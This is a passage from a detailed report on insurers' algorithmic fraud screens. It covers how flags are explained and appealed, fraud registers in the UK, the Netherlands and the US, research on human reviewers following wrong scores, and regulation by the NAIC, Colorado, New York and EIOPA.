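The case for secrecy is stronger while an investigation is under way. If an insurer tells a group suspected of staging crashes that it has found their shared phone number, the members can agree on an innocent explanation before anyone interviews them. A manager who works on financial crime told van den Berg and colleagues that an insurer should explain why a claim is taking longer, but need not describe everything the investigators are doing.

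The insurer can deal with much of this problem by delaying the explanation. It could tell the customer at once that the claim needs further checks and when to expect news, then give the reasons once the investigation ends. This works only if the investigation has a deadline and the insurer also explains flags on claims it eventually pays. Without those explanations, honest customers would be the least likely to learn why their claims were flagged.

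Delay harms the customer when the flag is due to an error, because the customer cannot correct a record that nobody has mentioned. Investigators can reduce this harm by asking neutral questions early, without revealing their suspicion. If they ask James Okafor to list his injury claims from the past three years and he says there were none, they have reason to check whether the three claims in his file belong to someone else.

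### Protecting other people's data

An explanation based on a network link almost always involves someone else. The sample letter does not name the two other customers, but it tells the recipient that her garage handled fraudulent claims. This could seriously damage an honest business whose customers lied without its knowledge. If the garage belongs to a sole trader, the information may also be personal data. A more cautious insurer could write that it is checking "the repairer's recent claims history" and ask the customer how she chose the garage.

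Removing names protects people's privacy well when a link passes through a large group, but poorly when the group is small. If an insurer tells a woman that someone else at her address has committed fraud, and she lives only with her brother, she will know it means him. A vaguer explanation would protect him but might leave her unable to object that they keep their finances separate and that his claim had nothing to do with hers.

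When Article 22 applies in the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires the insurer to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the policyholder can see. This protects both her and the insurer better than letting the insurer decide alone, but it is too slow for someone waiting for a car repair. The insurer could instead remove the household link and score the claim again. If the new score is below the threshold, the link was the only reason for the delay, and the insurer must decide whether her brother's record justifies keeping her waiting.

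## How can a flagged policyholder appeal or clear a fraud record?

Policyholders can rarely appeal a flag itself. They can challenge what the insurer does because of it, such as refusing the claim or adding them to a fraud register. The insurer then generally has to prove that they were dishonest. In the UK and the Netherlands, an independent complaints body can order the insurer to delete the record. In the United States, a disputed accusation of fraud usually has to go to court.

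Suppose the driver in the rear-end collision is honest and lives in Britain. The screen flags her claim in March, and for three months she hears only that the insurer is making enquiries. In June the insurer accuses her and her passenger of staging the crash. It refuses the claim, ends her policy and adds her name to the Insurance Fraud Register. The table shows her options and those of a driver in the same position in the Netherlands or the United States.

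| Route | Main time limits | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a UK insurer | The insurer has eight weeks to send a final response | Pay the claim and remove the record |
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Normally six months from the final response | Order the insurer to reconsider or pay, compensate the customer and remove records |
| Objection to a Dutch insurer about a register entry | The insurer has one month to decide | Remove or shorten the entry |
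| Kifid, the Dutch financial complaints institute | Six weeks to appeal against a ruling, where an appeal is possible | Order payment, remove or shorten entries and restore policies |
| US state insurance department | Varies by state | Make the insurer answer, and penalise breaches of claims rules |
| Court | Varies, and some US policies allow only a year or two | Decide whether fraud occurred and award damages |

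### A claim that is only delayed

Until June, the driver has no decision to appeal. She can complain about the delay, but this may not achieve much if the insurer has plausible reasons for its enquiries. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5957962*, Mr M complained that Tesco Underwriting was taking too long to handle his claim for damage to his parked car. Tesco replied in January 2025 that it had concerns about the claim, and in April it refused to pay. The ombudsman later found that Tesco's level of scrutiny had been proportionate.

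British law also gives policyholders a right to damages for late payment. Since 2017, the Insurance Act 2015 has required insurers to pay valid claims within a reasonable time, including time to investigate. But an insurer does not break this rule merely by withholding payment while it has reasonable grounds to dispute the claim. No published ruling appears to have decided whether a high fraud score alone is a reasonable ground. Policyholders must normally sue for these damages within a year of receiving the payment.

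### Complaining to the insurer and the ombudsman in the UK

After the refusal, the driver should ask for the reasons and for a copy of her data, and answer each accusation with documents. If the insurer rejects her complaint, or eight weeks pass without a final response, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers.

Customers may not realise that they can go to the ombudsman without the insurer's permission. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5824761*, a Zurich customer said the insurer had cancelled the policy and accused them of fraud in March 2025, then claimed that its letter was not a final decision. The customer suspected a deliberate attempt to delay access to the ombudsman. This is only the customer's account. The eight-week limit for insurers to respond to complaints exists partly to prevent such a stalemate.

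An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service first gives an opinion, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. That decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it, and she can still sue if she rejects it. For recent events, the ombudsman can award up to £455,000, according to the service's *FCA confirms increase award limits*.

Miss H, a Protector Insurance customer, cleared her name in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441*, for example. She claimed for water damage to her apartment and sent Protector a builder's quotes. Protector paid for the flooring but refused the rest because she had retyped the quotes in a Word document. She explained that the original format had not looked right, and supplied the builder's contact details and screenshots of her messages with him. The prices and the work were the same in both versions, and there was no evidence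 that Protector had contacted the builder.

The ombudsman agreed that the documents justified asking Miss H questions, but not refusing her claim once she had answered them. Protector had to reconsider the claim, repay any repair costs she had already paid, with 8% annual interest, and give her £500 for distress. It also had to remove any fraud markers from internal and external databases. Without such an order, an insurer could pay a claim and still leave the customer's fraud marker in place.

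The process can take a long time. The Financial Ombudsman Service resolved almost half of all its cases within three months in 2025/26 (*Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*), but Mr M went to the ombudsman in March 2025 and had until 29 December to accept or reject the final decision. *Our 16-month battle to prove we're not insurance fraudsters*, from Which?, describes a couple whom the insurer RSA accused of dishonesty over nail polish on a carpet. RSA cancelled their cover and put the wife on an industry fraud database, which greatly restricted the family's access to insurance while they fought the decision.

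A bill before Parliament would bring the ombudsman's "fair and reasonable" test closer to the FCA's rules and introduce a ten-year limit on complaints, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet* (2026). The FCA already prohibits insurers from rejecting claims unreasonably, so the effect on fraud disputes could be small. The effect would be larger if insurers could argue that following the FCA's procedures was enough, even if their evidence of fraud was weak.

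### Kifid and the third car key

A Dutch customer objects first to the insurer and then to its board. After that, the customer can go to a court, the data protection authority or Kifid. Kifid's ruling binds both sides if they agreed to this in advance. Health insurance disputes go to a separate complaints body.

Kifid (2025) ruled on the case of a man who reported his BMW stolen from a street in Rotterdam in August 2022. Police found the car in November with no sign of a break-in and a third working key inside. He had handed in two keys and said he had never ordered another. He had also given the police the wrong date for when he parked the car, and the car's computer had recorded faults that he had not mentioned. The insurer, ASR, concluded in May 2023 that he had staged the theft. It ended his policies, demanded €5,981 in investigation costs, and put him on external registers for five years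 and internal ones for eight.

ASR's expert insisted that the third key was an original BMW part, which would have required the owner's cooperation. The owner's expert disagreed, and in November 2024 the two experts opened the key and found another manufacturer's electronics inside. ASR's expert then argued that someone must have copied the data from one of the owner's keys, and that the owner was therefore probably still involved.

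Kifid called the technical findings remarkable but not conclusive. Nobody could establish who had made the key or when, so a third party could have made it. The owner had volunteered that he might have the date wrong before the investigator told him what the key data showed, which made an honest mistake believable. Twenty-two months after the accusation, Kifid gave ASR a week to delete every register entry, withdraw its report to the industry's fraud centre and restore the policies if the owner wanted them.

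### State insurance departments and bad-faith lawsuits

Filing a complaint with a US state insurance department is free, and the insurer must reply. In California, the insurer has 21 days to answer the department's questions. The department can check whether the insurer missed a deadline or failed to explain a denial, but it generally can't decide which side is telling the truth about a crash. A complaint is therefore more useful against an unexplained delay than against a detailed accusation of fraud.

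A policyholder can instead sue for the money due under the policy. In many states she can also sue for bad faith, which broadly means the insurer acted unreasonably in handling or refusing the claim. A leading case, *Gruenberg v. Aetna* (1973), began with a fire at a Los Angeles restaurant. The owner alleged that the insurers' adjuster had told an arson investigator the restaurant had too much insurance. Prosecutors charged the owner, but a magistrate dismissed the charges. The insurers still refused to pay because he had not answered their questions under oath while the criminal case was pending. The California Supreme Court allowed him to seek damages beyond the value of the policy.

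Bad-faith damages can cover distress and sometimes include punitive damages, so they give insurers a stronger reason to investigate carefully than the ombudsman's £500 does. But an insurer can usually defend itself by showing that it had a reasonable basis for refusing the claim, even if the refusal was wrong. Some states, including New York, also restrict these lawsuits much more than others. Whatever the country, a customer with a £2,000 or $2,000 repair bill may not find it worthwhile to sue.

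### The burden and standard of proof

The policyholder normally has to prove first only that she suffered a loss the policy covers. If she does, the insurer has to justify refusing the claim for fraud, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5767491* explains. For example, a driver suspected of conspiring with her passenger would have to show that there was a crash and that it damaged her car, but would not have to prove that there was no conspiracy.

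The Insurance Act 2015 sets out what a British insurer can do about a fraudulent claim, but doesn't define fraud or specify how to prove it. The courts apply the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Edwin Coe's *Policyholder defeats insurer's fraud allegations* describes a 2025 case in which the insurer, Aviva, had to prove that a hotel's owner deliberately caused a leak from a tank in the loft, and lost. US courts also place the burden on the insurer, and some states require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, a higher standard.

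In *Versloot Dredging* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an insurer must pay an otherwise valid claim even if the policyholder lied, provided the lie made no difference to what they were entitled to. The Insurance Act also stops consumer policies from giving insurers harsher remedies for fraudulent claims than the Act allows. Some policies still give insurers wide powers. One quoted in the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4281335* lets the insurer cancel without notice when it "reasonably suspects fraud", which is much easier to show than fraud. A customer could challenge a cancellation based only on suspicion, because the ombudsman considers the law and the FCA's rules as well as the policy.

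The Financial Ombudsman Service decides whether the insurer treated the customer fairly, not whether she committed fraud, so losing a complaint is not a conviction. It expects the insurer to have "clear strong proof" for such a serious allegation, and says a list of concerns and discrepancies will rarely be enough. A customer who wins has therefore shown that the insurer's evidence was inadequate.

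The ombudsman's 2013/14 review warned that some insurers that suspected fraud but could not prove it were refusing claims on the grounds that the customer had failed to disclose something, according to Insurance News' *British insurers 'must prove' fraud suspicions*. The driver should therefore check that her original application was accurate before she complains, because the insurer may look there for another reason to refuse.

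### Evidence the customer cannot see

*Ombudsman determinations fraud and nemesis*, a 2015 article by the law firm HSF Kramer, argues that insurance fraud is "notoriously difficult" to establish before the ombudsman. There are generally no hearings, and the insurer cannot cross-examine the customer or force her to hand over all her documents. This is a fair point, but the informal process can also harm customers.

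Mr M's case depended on an engineer's report that the other driver's insurer had commissioned. The ombudsman service's first investigator thought Tesco had refused the claim unfairly. Tesco then obtained the full report, in which the engineer concluded that the damage to the two cars did not match Mr M's account, and a second investigator sided with Tesco. The ombudsman agreed but could not show Mr M the report because it was confidential. She may well have been right, but he could not ask another engineer to check the measurements. The owner of the BMW won largely because his expert could examine the key.

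### Whether an algorithm's score counts as proof

The evidence in the disputes described below, over Miss H's quotes, Mr M's car, the BMW and the Dutch chalet, does not include a fraud score. Insurers may have used a score to choose these claims for investigation and then relied on other evidence. No published British or Dutch ruling appears to treat a score alone as proof of insurance fraud.

The way Kifid treats anonymous tips suggests how it might treat a fraud score. In Kifid (2026), a fire destroyed a man's chalet, causing €125,000 of damage, and an informant told the insurer that the man had started it. Several details in the tip were correct, including that he had bought petrol that evening, increased his cover and had an earlier fire. The site's entry barrier also showed that he had come and gone more often than he remembered. Kifid found that the correct details did not make the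 tip sufficient objective evidence, and that a stressed man could honestly misremember times when interviewed weeks later. It ordered the insurer to pay the €125,000 with interest.

A high score can likewise combine several accurate facts that have an innocent explanation. It also usually doesn't show that fraud is more likely than not, which would take a probability above 50%. In the Belgian study, only about 7% of the top-scoring tenth of claims were known frauds. Even if 60% of flagged claims were fraudulent, refusing them all would mean refusing 40 honest people in every 100. An insurer that wants to rely on the facts behind a score should have to prove them separately, for example by showing that the driver and her passenger really were in two earlier crashes together.

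### What fraud registers and claims databases record

A successful complaint about a claim may not correct every database that lists the claim. Some of these databases record fraud findings, while others record ordinary claims but can still affect a later fraud score.

| Database | Entry test | Who can see it | How long entries last | Copy and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Fraud Register (UK) | Dishonesty is more likely than not, the insurer has acted on it, and the person has been notified | Members of the Insurance Fraud Bureau | Five years | Copy from the bureau; correction through the insurer |
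| Cifas (UK) | Reasonable grounds to believe there was fraud, with evidence good enough to report to the police | Member banks, lenders, insurers and others | Usually up to six years | Free copy within a month; correction through the organisation that filed it |
| Claims and Underwriting Exchange (UK) | A reported incident, without any suspicion | Insurers | Six years after the claim closes | Copy within a month; correction through the insurer |
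| External referral register (Netherlands) | Involvement is sufficiently established, and registration is proportionate | Participating financial institutions | Up to eight years | Copy and correction through the insurer |
| C.L.U.E. claims history (US) | A reported claim, without any suspicion | Mainly insurers that are pricing a policy | Up to seven years | Free yearly copy; the agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute |
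| ClaimSearch (US) | A reported claim, without any suspicion | Insurers, investigators and law enforcement | No single public limit | Federal rights to a copy and correction may not apply |

An insurer can add someone to the UK's Insurance Fraud Register without a court or other outsider agreeing that they committed fraud. The insurer must have acted on the fraud, but refusing the claim is enough. The register's *What is the impact of insurance fraud?* nevertheless calls the people on it "known insurance fraudsters". Each insurer decides how to use an entry, and may charge the person more or decline them. The register warns that people on it may also have difficulty getting loans and mortgages.

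Someone who thinks an entry on the register is wrong must first raise it with the insurer that made it. If the Insurance Fraud Bureau handles the complaint instead, it promises a full response within 40 business days, after which the person can go to the ombudsman or a court. When the register launched, an industry representative called wrongful entries the "biggest reputational risk", according to Insurance Times' *Names and personal details of convicted fraudsters*.

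Cifas, a non-profit organisation, shares fraud records across many industries, so an insurance dispute recorded there could affect a bank account. Cifas' *Click here to apply for your DSAR* advises people to avoid companies that charge a fee and guarantee to remove a marker.

The Claims and Underwriting Exchange records incidents that may lead to a claim, according to MIB's *Managing your data*. If the driver is cleared of fraud, her crash will stay on this database and may still affect her premiums. If James Okafor's file contains his cousin's injury claims, he should check this database as well as the fraud registers.

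Dutch insurers share their external register with banks and other lenders. More than 160 institutions participate, according to *Vragen van de leden Mutluer en Nijboer* (Mutluer, Nijboer and Kaag, 2023), a set of parliamentary questions with the finance minister's answers. An institution that searches for a name first sees only whether there is a match. Its security department must then ask the security department of the insurer that made the entry for details. Insurers normally have to notify the person, but may delay this to protect an investigation. If they do, the person should learn of the entry when another insurer's search finds it.

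The length of a Dutch entry must also be proportionate, so even people who did mislead their insurer can appeal it. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2024-0007* (2024), homeowners had claimed for storm damage to roof boards that were already in a very poor state. Kifid accepted that this was fraud but cut the entry from five years to three. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2023-0587* (2023), a customer had waited too long to challenge the entry itself but could still challenge its length.

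US policyholders have the weakest rights over databases used only to investigate claims. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers C.L.U.E., a database run by the data company LexisNexis, but may not cover a search of Verisk's ClaimSearch to assess a claim. State laws generally protect insurers from lawsuits over suspicions they report in good faith to state fraud bureaus or to the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an industry body. *The dark side of Big Data* (Kochenburger, 2018) criticised consumers' inadequate rights to obtain and correct such information, and warned that an honest person could be "tagged as an undesirable customer" in future.

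### What remains after an entry is deleted

Deleting the driver's entry does not automatically change scores the insurer has already calculated for other people. In the five-claim BiRank example, every score came from one known fraud, C4. If investigators later cleared C4, the other customers would keep their scores until the insurer ran the calculation again, and then all five scores would fall to zero.

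Under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data must tell those it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This should help the driver at other insurers. It is less clear whether her passenger can demand a new score, and he may not know that her record affected his. Neither the order in Miss H's case nor Kifid's orders on the BMW and the chalet mention the scores of linked people or the training of models.

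Correcting the training data usually has a smaller effect. If a model has learned from 1,000 fraud labels, removing one will barely change its weights. Many wrong labels with the same cause would matter much more, for example if one expert had misidentified dozens of car keys. The insurer would then need to correct all the wrong labels and retrain the model.

Deletion can also remove useful evidence. If the insurer erases the fraud label, the model treats the driver's claim like one that nobody checked, even though investigators looked hard and found nothing. Recording the claim as cleared would be better, but it might not help her neighbours much if the model, like one of the Belgian ones, counts nearby cleared claims against them.

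### Searches of insurers' own books

A fraud record can also exist only inside one company. In November, Hughes (2026) asked in *Avengers Assemble* whether AI was "killing off the fraud database", because it now lets major insurers spot rogue claimants across their own books of business. Mergers make these internal searches more powerful. Recamara reports in *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* that Aviva's 2025 fraud figures were the first to combine data from its own brands and Direct Line's.

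An insurer cannot find a claim made to a competitor in its own records, however good its software is. A Dutch customer said they had lost a borrowed pair of Cartier sunglasses in the sea and submitted an AI-generated invoice as proof. A search of the industry's shared database found a claim for the same sunglasses at another insurer. Both claims were invented, according to *Meer fraudeurs gepakt, hoogste besparing in vijf jaar* (2025), a factsheet from the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars.

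The British insurance industry is still investing in shared data. The Insurance Fraud Bureau planned to launch a platform in 2026 that combines insurers' transactions with records of suspected and confirmed fraud, according to Insurance Post's *IFB to launch integrated fraud database in 2026*. Large insurers therefore seem more likely to use both kinds of search than to replace one with the other.

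Both developments could make records harder to challenge. The Insurance Fraud Register has a published entry test and requires notice, but a British insurer's private watch list may have neither. Sharing records of suspicion could spread unproven accusations to other companies. The Dutch system is a partial model, because an industry code sets conditions for internal registers and Kifid can order insurers to delete entries from them.

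### How often challenges succeed

The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of all complaints in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before. These figures cover every financial product, including bank accounts and loans, and the service does not appear to publish a separate rate for insurance fraud.

The Dutch figures are more useful because they concern fraud registers. According to Mutluer and colleagues, Kifid handled 102 complaints about insurers' entries in 2021 and 135 in 2022. Its committee ruled wholly or partly for the customer in 17% of cases in 2021 and 21% in 2022. These low percentages are misleading because just over half of the complaints each year ended in mediation. Among the rest, customers won at least partly in more than 34% of cases in 2021 and more than 42% in 2022.

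Most of these victories were partial. In 2022, customers won completely in 3% of all complaints and partly in 18%. A mediated settlement can also shorten a fraud entry instead of removing it, so neither figure measures the proportion of complainants who were innocent.

According to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Factsheet fraude 2024* (2024), Kifid issued twelve rulings on fraud and external registration in 2024. It ordered the entry removed in four cases and shortened in one, and left it unchanged in seven. Insurers made 3,567 external entries that year, or about 300 for every ruling. In 2023, they made 3,177, and Kifid ordered four entries removed and four shortened.

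These numbers do not show that a third of all entries are wrong, since people with a good case are more likely to persist. Unchallenged entries may be wrong too. Some people accept an entry because they were dishonest, but others don't know how to object or can't face a dispute that may last two years. Reviewing a random sample of unchallenged entries would give a much better estimate of the error rate.

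### Whether human reviewers correct errors

Every route depends on someone willing to disagree with the original decision. The Michigan reversals showed that having an investigator involved does not guarantee this. No published experiments appear to have tested how insurance investigators respond to wrong fraud scores, but research in other fields gives some idea of what to expect.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists often followed a wrong suggestion that they could have corrected by looking at the image.

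More reassuringly, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found in 2023 that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. They ran three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants. In one of the other two, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefit scandal had recently made them more careful.

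The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information. An insurance reviewer who sees only a score of 78 and a list of warning signs has much less information with which to question the score.

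These experiments and the disputes above suggest that a reviewer needs four things:

- Authority to pay the claim and remove the record, without needing approval from the team that made the accusation.
- Enough time to read the file and contact people who could confirm the customer's account, such as Miss H's builder.
- The underlying evidence, including the original photographs, the records behind each network link and the customer's reply. Mr M's case changed direction once an investigator saw the full engineering report.
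- Independence from the first decision. When ASR's expert turned out to be wrong about the BMW key, he found another reason to suspect the owner, which a new expert might not have done.

Kochenburger recommends that an experienced adjuster quickly evaluate every flagged claim, so that valid ones are not delayed. An insurer could also ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the score. To test whether this works, the insurer could occasionally attach a high score to a claim it knows is honest and count how many reviewers release it.

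## What do regulators require insurers to test and document?

Most insurance regulators expect insurers to keep records of how they use AI, usually including its use in fraud screens. Almost none require insurers to measure how often their screens flag honest customers, or to compare that rate between ethnic groups. The most detailed testing rules cover underwriting and pricing. Many US insurers are also legally required to look for and report fraud, which gives them a reason to flag more claims.

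| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does it cover fraud screens? | Main demands | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin (2023) | Guidance on existing state law | Yes, by name | A written AI programme, with testing and records | State examinations, and penalties under existing insurance laws |
| NAIC evaluation tool (2026 draft) | Sets no new standards, but insurers may have to answer | Yes | Lists of AI systems, tests and data | State examinations |
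| Colorado's 2021 law and its rules | Yes | Yes, if the screen uses outside consumer data | Governance, tests for unfair discrimination and yearly reports | Fines and orders |
| New York circular letter (2024) | Guidance on existing state law | Only if the screen affects underwriting or pricing | Tests for unequal effects and a search for fairer alternatives | State examinations |
| State laws on health claim denials | Yes | Generally no | A clinician decides what is medically necessary | State regulators |
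| EIOPA opinion (2025) | Guidance on existing EU law | Yes, for most motor and home screens | Fairness, explanation, human oversight and redress | National supervisors |
| UK Consumer Duty (2023) | Yes | Yes, through its effects on customers | Good outcomes, and monitoring of differences between groups | Fines and compensation |

### The NAIC model bulletin

The NAIC, the US state insurance regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. It has no force in a state until that state's insurance department issues it, and departments can change the text. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it by early 2026. Similarly, an NAIC representative said in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) that about half the states had adopted it in full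 or in part. Colorado and New York have their own rules instead.

In the bulletin, regulators remind insurers that the laws on unfair trade practices and claims handling still apply when software makes or supports a decision. They expect each insurer to have a written programme for its AI systems, and they name fraud detection among the activities it should cover. The programme should make senior managers responsible for it, set standards for data, and include testing for errors and bias. Controls should be stricter where a mistake could do more harm. An insurer that buys its fraud detection system from a vendor remains responsible for the results and should try to get the right to audit the vendor.

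In the bulletin, regulators encourage insurers to test for bias but don't prescribe a method, a frequency or a maximum gap between groups. They also accept that an insurer may comply with the law in other ways. If a department found a weak programme, it would normally still have to show that the insurer had broken an insurance law, for example by delaying valid claims without good reason.

### How the evaluation tool treats a fraud screen

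NAIC next created a set of questionnaires to help state examiners find out what insurers are doing with AI. Originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, it is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Regulators do not have to use it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). However, Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* notes that a participating state can require insurers to answer.

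Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately. The fifth draft, published by NAIC (2026) at the end of August, has four parts:

- Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems and models by activity, with a row for fraud, waste and abuse.
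- Exhibit B covers governance, including who is responsible and how the insurer oversees vendors.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk models.
- Exhibit D lists the data that the models use.

An insurer that completed all four exhibits for a fraud screen would explain in Exhibit B whether a person is involved in decisions, how it finds and resolves errors, how it tracks complaints, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. In Exhibit C, it would describe its tests for accuracy and unfair discrimination, give the date of the latest test, and list any regulatory action over the model. Exhibit D has rows for location, household composition, crime statistics, social media and voice analysis. It has no row for links between claimants, but regulators can add one.

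None of the questions requires insurers to report a false positive rate, the precision of the flags or a comparison of flag rates between groups. An insurer could truthfully answer that it tests its screen every quarter without revealing whether most of the people it flags are honest.

Insurers also set their own criteria for a high-risk model, so they could leave a fraud screen out of Exhibit C by classifying it as low-risk, unless the regulator objected. A model has "direct consumer impact" if it suggests or makes decisions that could determine an outcome such as a claim denial. The definition applies less to internal tools that don't materially affect a particular customer. An insurer might argue that a fraud flag is internal because an investigator makes the final decision. That argument is weak if the flag delays a customer's payment by three months, but the draft does not mention delay.

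An "adverse consumer outcome" is defined as one that harms the consumer in a way that violates insurance standards, so an honest driver's 70-day wait would not count if the rule allowed 80 days.

Regulators or insurers also set a materiality threshold, which NAIC defines as the amount of money that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. Suppose a screen wrongly delays 500 claims of $3,000 each. The $1.5 million in delayed payments would hardly matter to an insurer with $2 billion in premiums, but could matter a great deal to the 500 customers. Exhibit A reduces this problem by listing consumer impact in separate columns, provided the insurer doesn't use the financial threshold to decide which models to list.

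In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the pilot's scope had widened. NAIC's draft is broader in its treatment of simple statistics and now explicitly counts generalized linear models, a family of standard statistical methods, as machine learning. The logistic regression in the Belgian claims study belongs to this family, so an insurer could not exclude a similar screen by calling it ordinary statistics. A screen that used only fixed rules, as Michigan's MiDAS did, might count as an AI system but not as an AI model, because NAIC defines a model as something that learns from data.

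### What happened at the November meeting

Regulators had planned to revise the tool twice more and consider a seventh draft at NAIC's fall meeting in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. In August, they still aimed to adopt it at that meeting, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). There appears to be no published record of the decision, so it is unclear whether they adopted the tool, changed it or postponed the vote. Adoption would make other states more likely to use the questions but would not require them to.

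The same minutes describe a separate plan to supervise companies that sell data and models to insurers. The plan covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance. If regulators adopted it in that form, a vendor that sold both a pricing model and a claims fraud screen would have to register only the pricing model.

### Colorado and New York

Colorado has the strongest state law on discriminatory algorithms in insurance. The 2021 statute covers outside consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and court records, and any model that uses such data. It applies to claims management as well as pricing, so it can cover fraud screening. But it probably doesn't cover a claims network that an insurer built entirely from its own files.

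Under the statute, an unequal result is unfair discrimination only if the data correlate with a protected trait such as race, the result is disproportionately negative for that group, and the effect "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". If a fraud screen uses purchased credit data and flags honest Black customers twice as often as honest white ones, the insurer might defend the difference by showing that the data predict fraud. Because of selective labels, it would need better evidence than its own record of past fraud findings.

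Colorado's insurance commissioner implements the law through regulations. The first, in 2023, covered life insurers, and the commissioner extended it to private motor and health insurers in October 2025. These insurers must keep an inventory of their models, document how they test for unfair discrimination, have a process for complaints and report to the state every year. The commissioner can impose fines or order an insurer to stop a practice. Colorado also drafted a more specific testing rule in 2023, but it dealt only with life insurance underwriting.

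New York's Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The department expects an insurer to check whether a model or outside data source disproportionately affects a protected group. If so, the insurer should establish whether there is a legitimate reason and then look for a less discriminatory alternative. It should repeat the tests regularly and document them. These steps resemble the disparate impact test in US housing law. The letter covers only underwriting and pricing, so it could apply to a screen for application fraud that affects whether someone gets a policy, but not to a screen that only selects claims for investigation.

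### Other state proposals

Connecticut already requires insurers based in the state to certify every year that their use of AI complies with its bulletin, and it may soon add requirements for claims. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

California's insurance department is still asking insurers how they use AI and plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). In a 2022 bulletin, the department warned insurers about alleged racial bias in claims handling, including for claims from inner-city postcodes. It reminded them of their existing duties but set no test for fraud screens.

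### Laws that require a person to deny a claim

Several states have passed laws to stop software from denying health care by itself. California's took effect in January 2025 and requires a doctor or other qualified clinician to make decisions about medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws with similar aims in 2025.

These laws offer little protection to someone whose motor or home claim has been flagged as possible fraud, because they concern whether a treatment is necessary, not whether a claimant is honest. The Texas law expressly exempts fraud detection from its restrictions on AI. In 2025, Florida's legislature considered but did not pass a bill that would have required a qualified person to decide claim denials in other types of insurance too.

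Such a rule would still leave a gap, because a fraud screen can delay a claim for months before anyone denies it. Human involvement is also hard to verify. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told NAIC's working group in August that the most consistent answer he heard from insurers about governance was that "a human is in the loop." Most said so in conversation, and he had seen little documentation. He suggested that an insurer should be able to show an example of a person challenging or changing a result.

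### Federal moves against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, asserting federal authority over AI regulation (Respan, 2026). The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It criticised Colorado's general AI law of 2024, which covers algorithmic discrimination, but not the state's 2021 insurance law.

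An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI rules. In June, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, and that Congress had stalled.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act, which State Farm invoked in the Huskey case, also gives state insurance rules some protection from conflicting federal laws. Congress could remove this protection by stating clearly that a new AI law applies to insurance. Until then, the order may discourage some states from adopting new rules, but existing rules remain in force. The federal retreat from disparate impact in housing does not change Colorado's insurance law either.

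### EIOPA's opinion

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. Addressed to national supervisors, it explains how existing EU insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. These include most fraud screens for motor and home claims. The opinion does not bind insurers, but national supervisors can enforce the laws it explains.

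EIOPA expects insurers to start by assessing the risk of each system, including how many customers it affects and how seriously. An insurer could then justify lighter controls for a tool that sorts incoming post than for one that can stop a claim payment. EIOPA's expectations on three subjects are particularly relevant to a fraud screen:

- Fairness: insurers should try to remove bias from their data and regularly monitor the system's results, using fairness measures where appropriate.
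- Explanation: a supervisor or auditor should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works, while a customer should get a simple one. If a model is too complex to explain fully, the insurer should compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight.
- Redress: customers whom an AI system has harmed should have an adequate way to complain and seek a remedy.

EIOPA's guidance is broader than the NAIC bulletin because it connects testing with what happens to the customer afterwards. If an insurer followed it closely, a policyholder whose claim was delayed by a wrong garage record could complain about the flag as well as any later refusal. But EIOPA does not specify a fairness measure, so an insurer could report equal precision even if honest members of one group were twice as likely to be flagged, as in the example of groups C and D.

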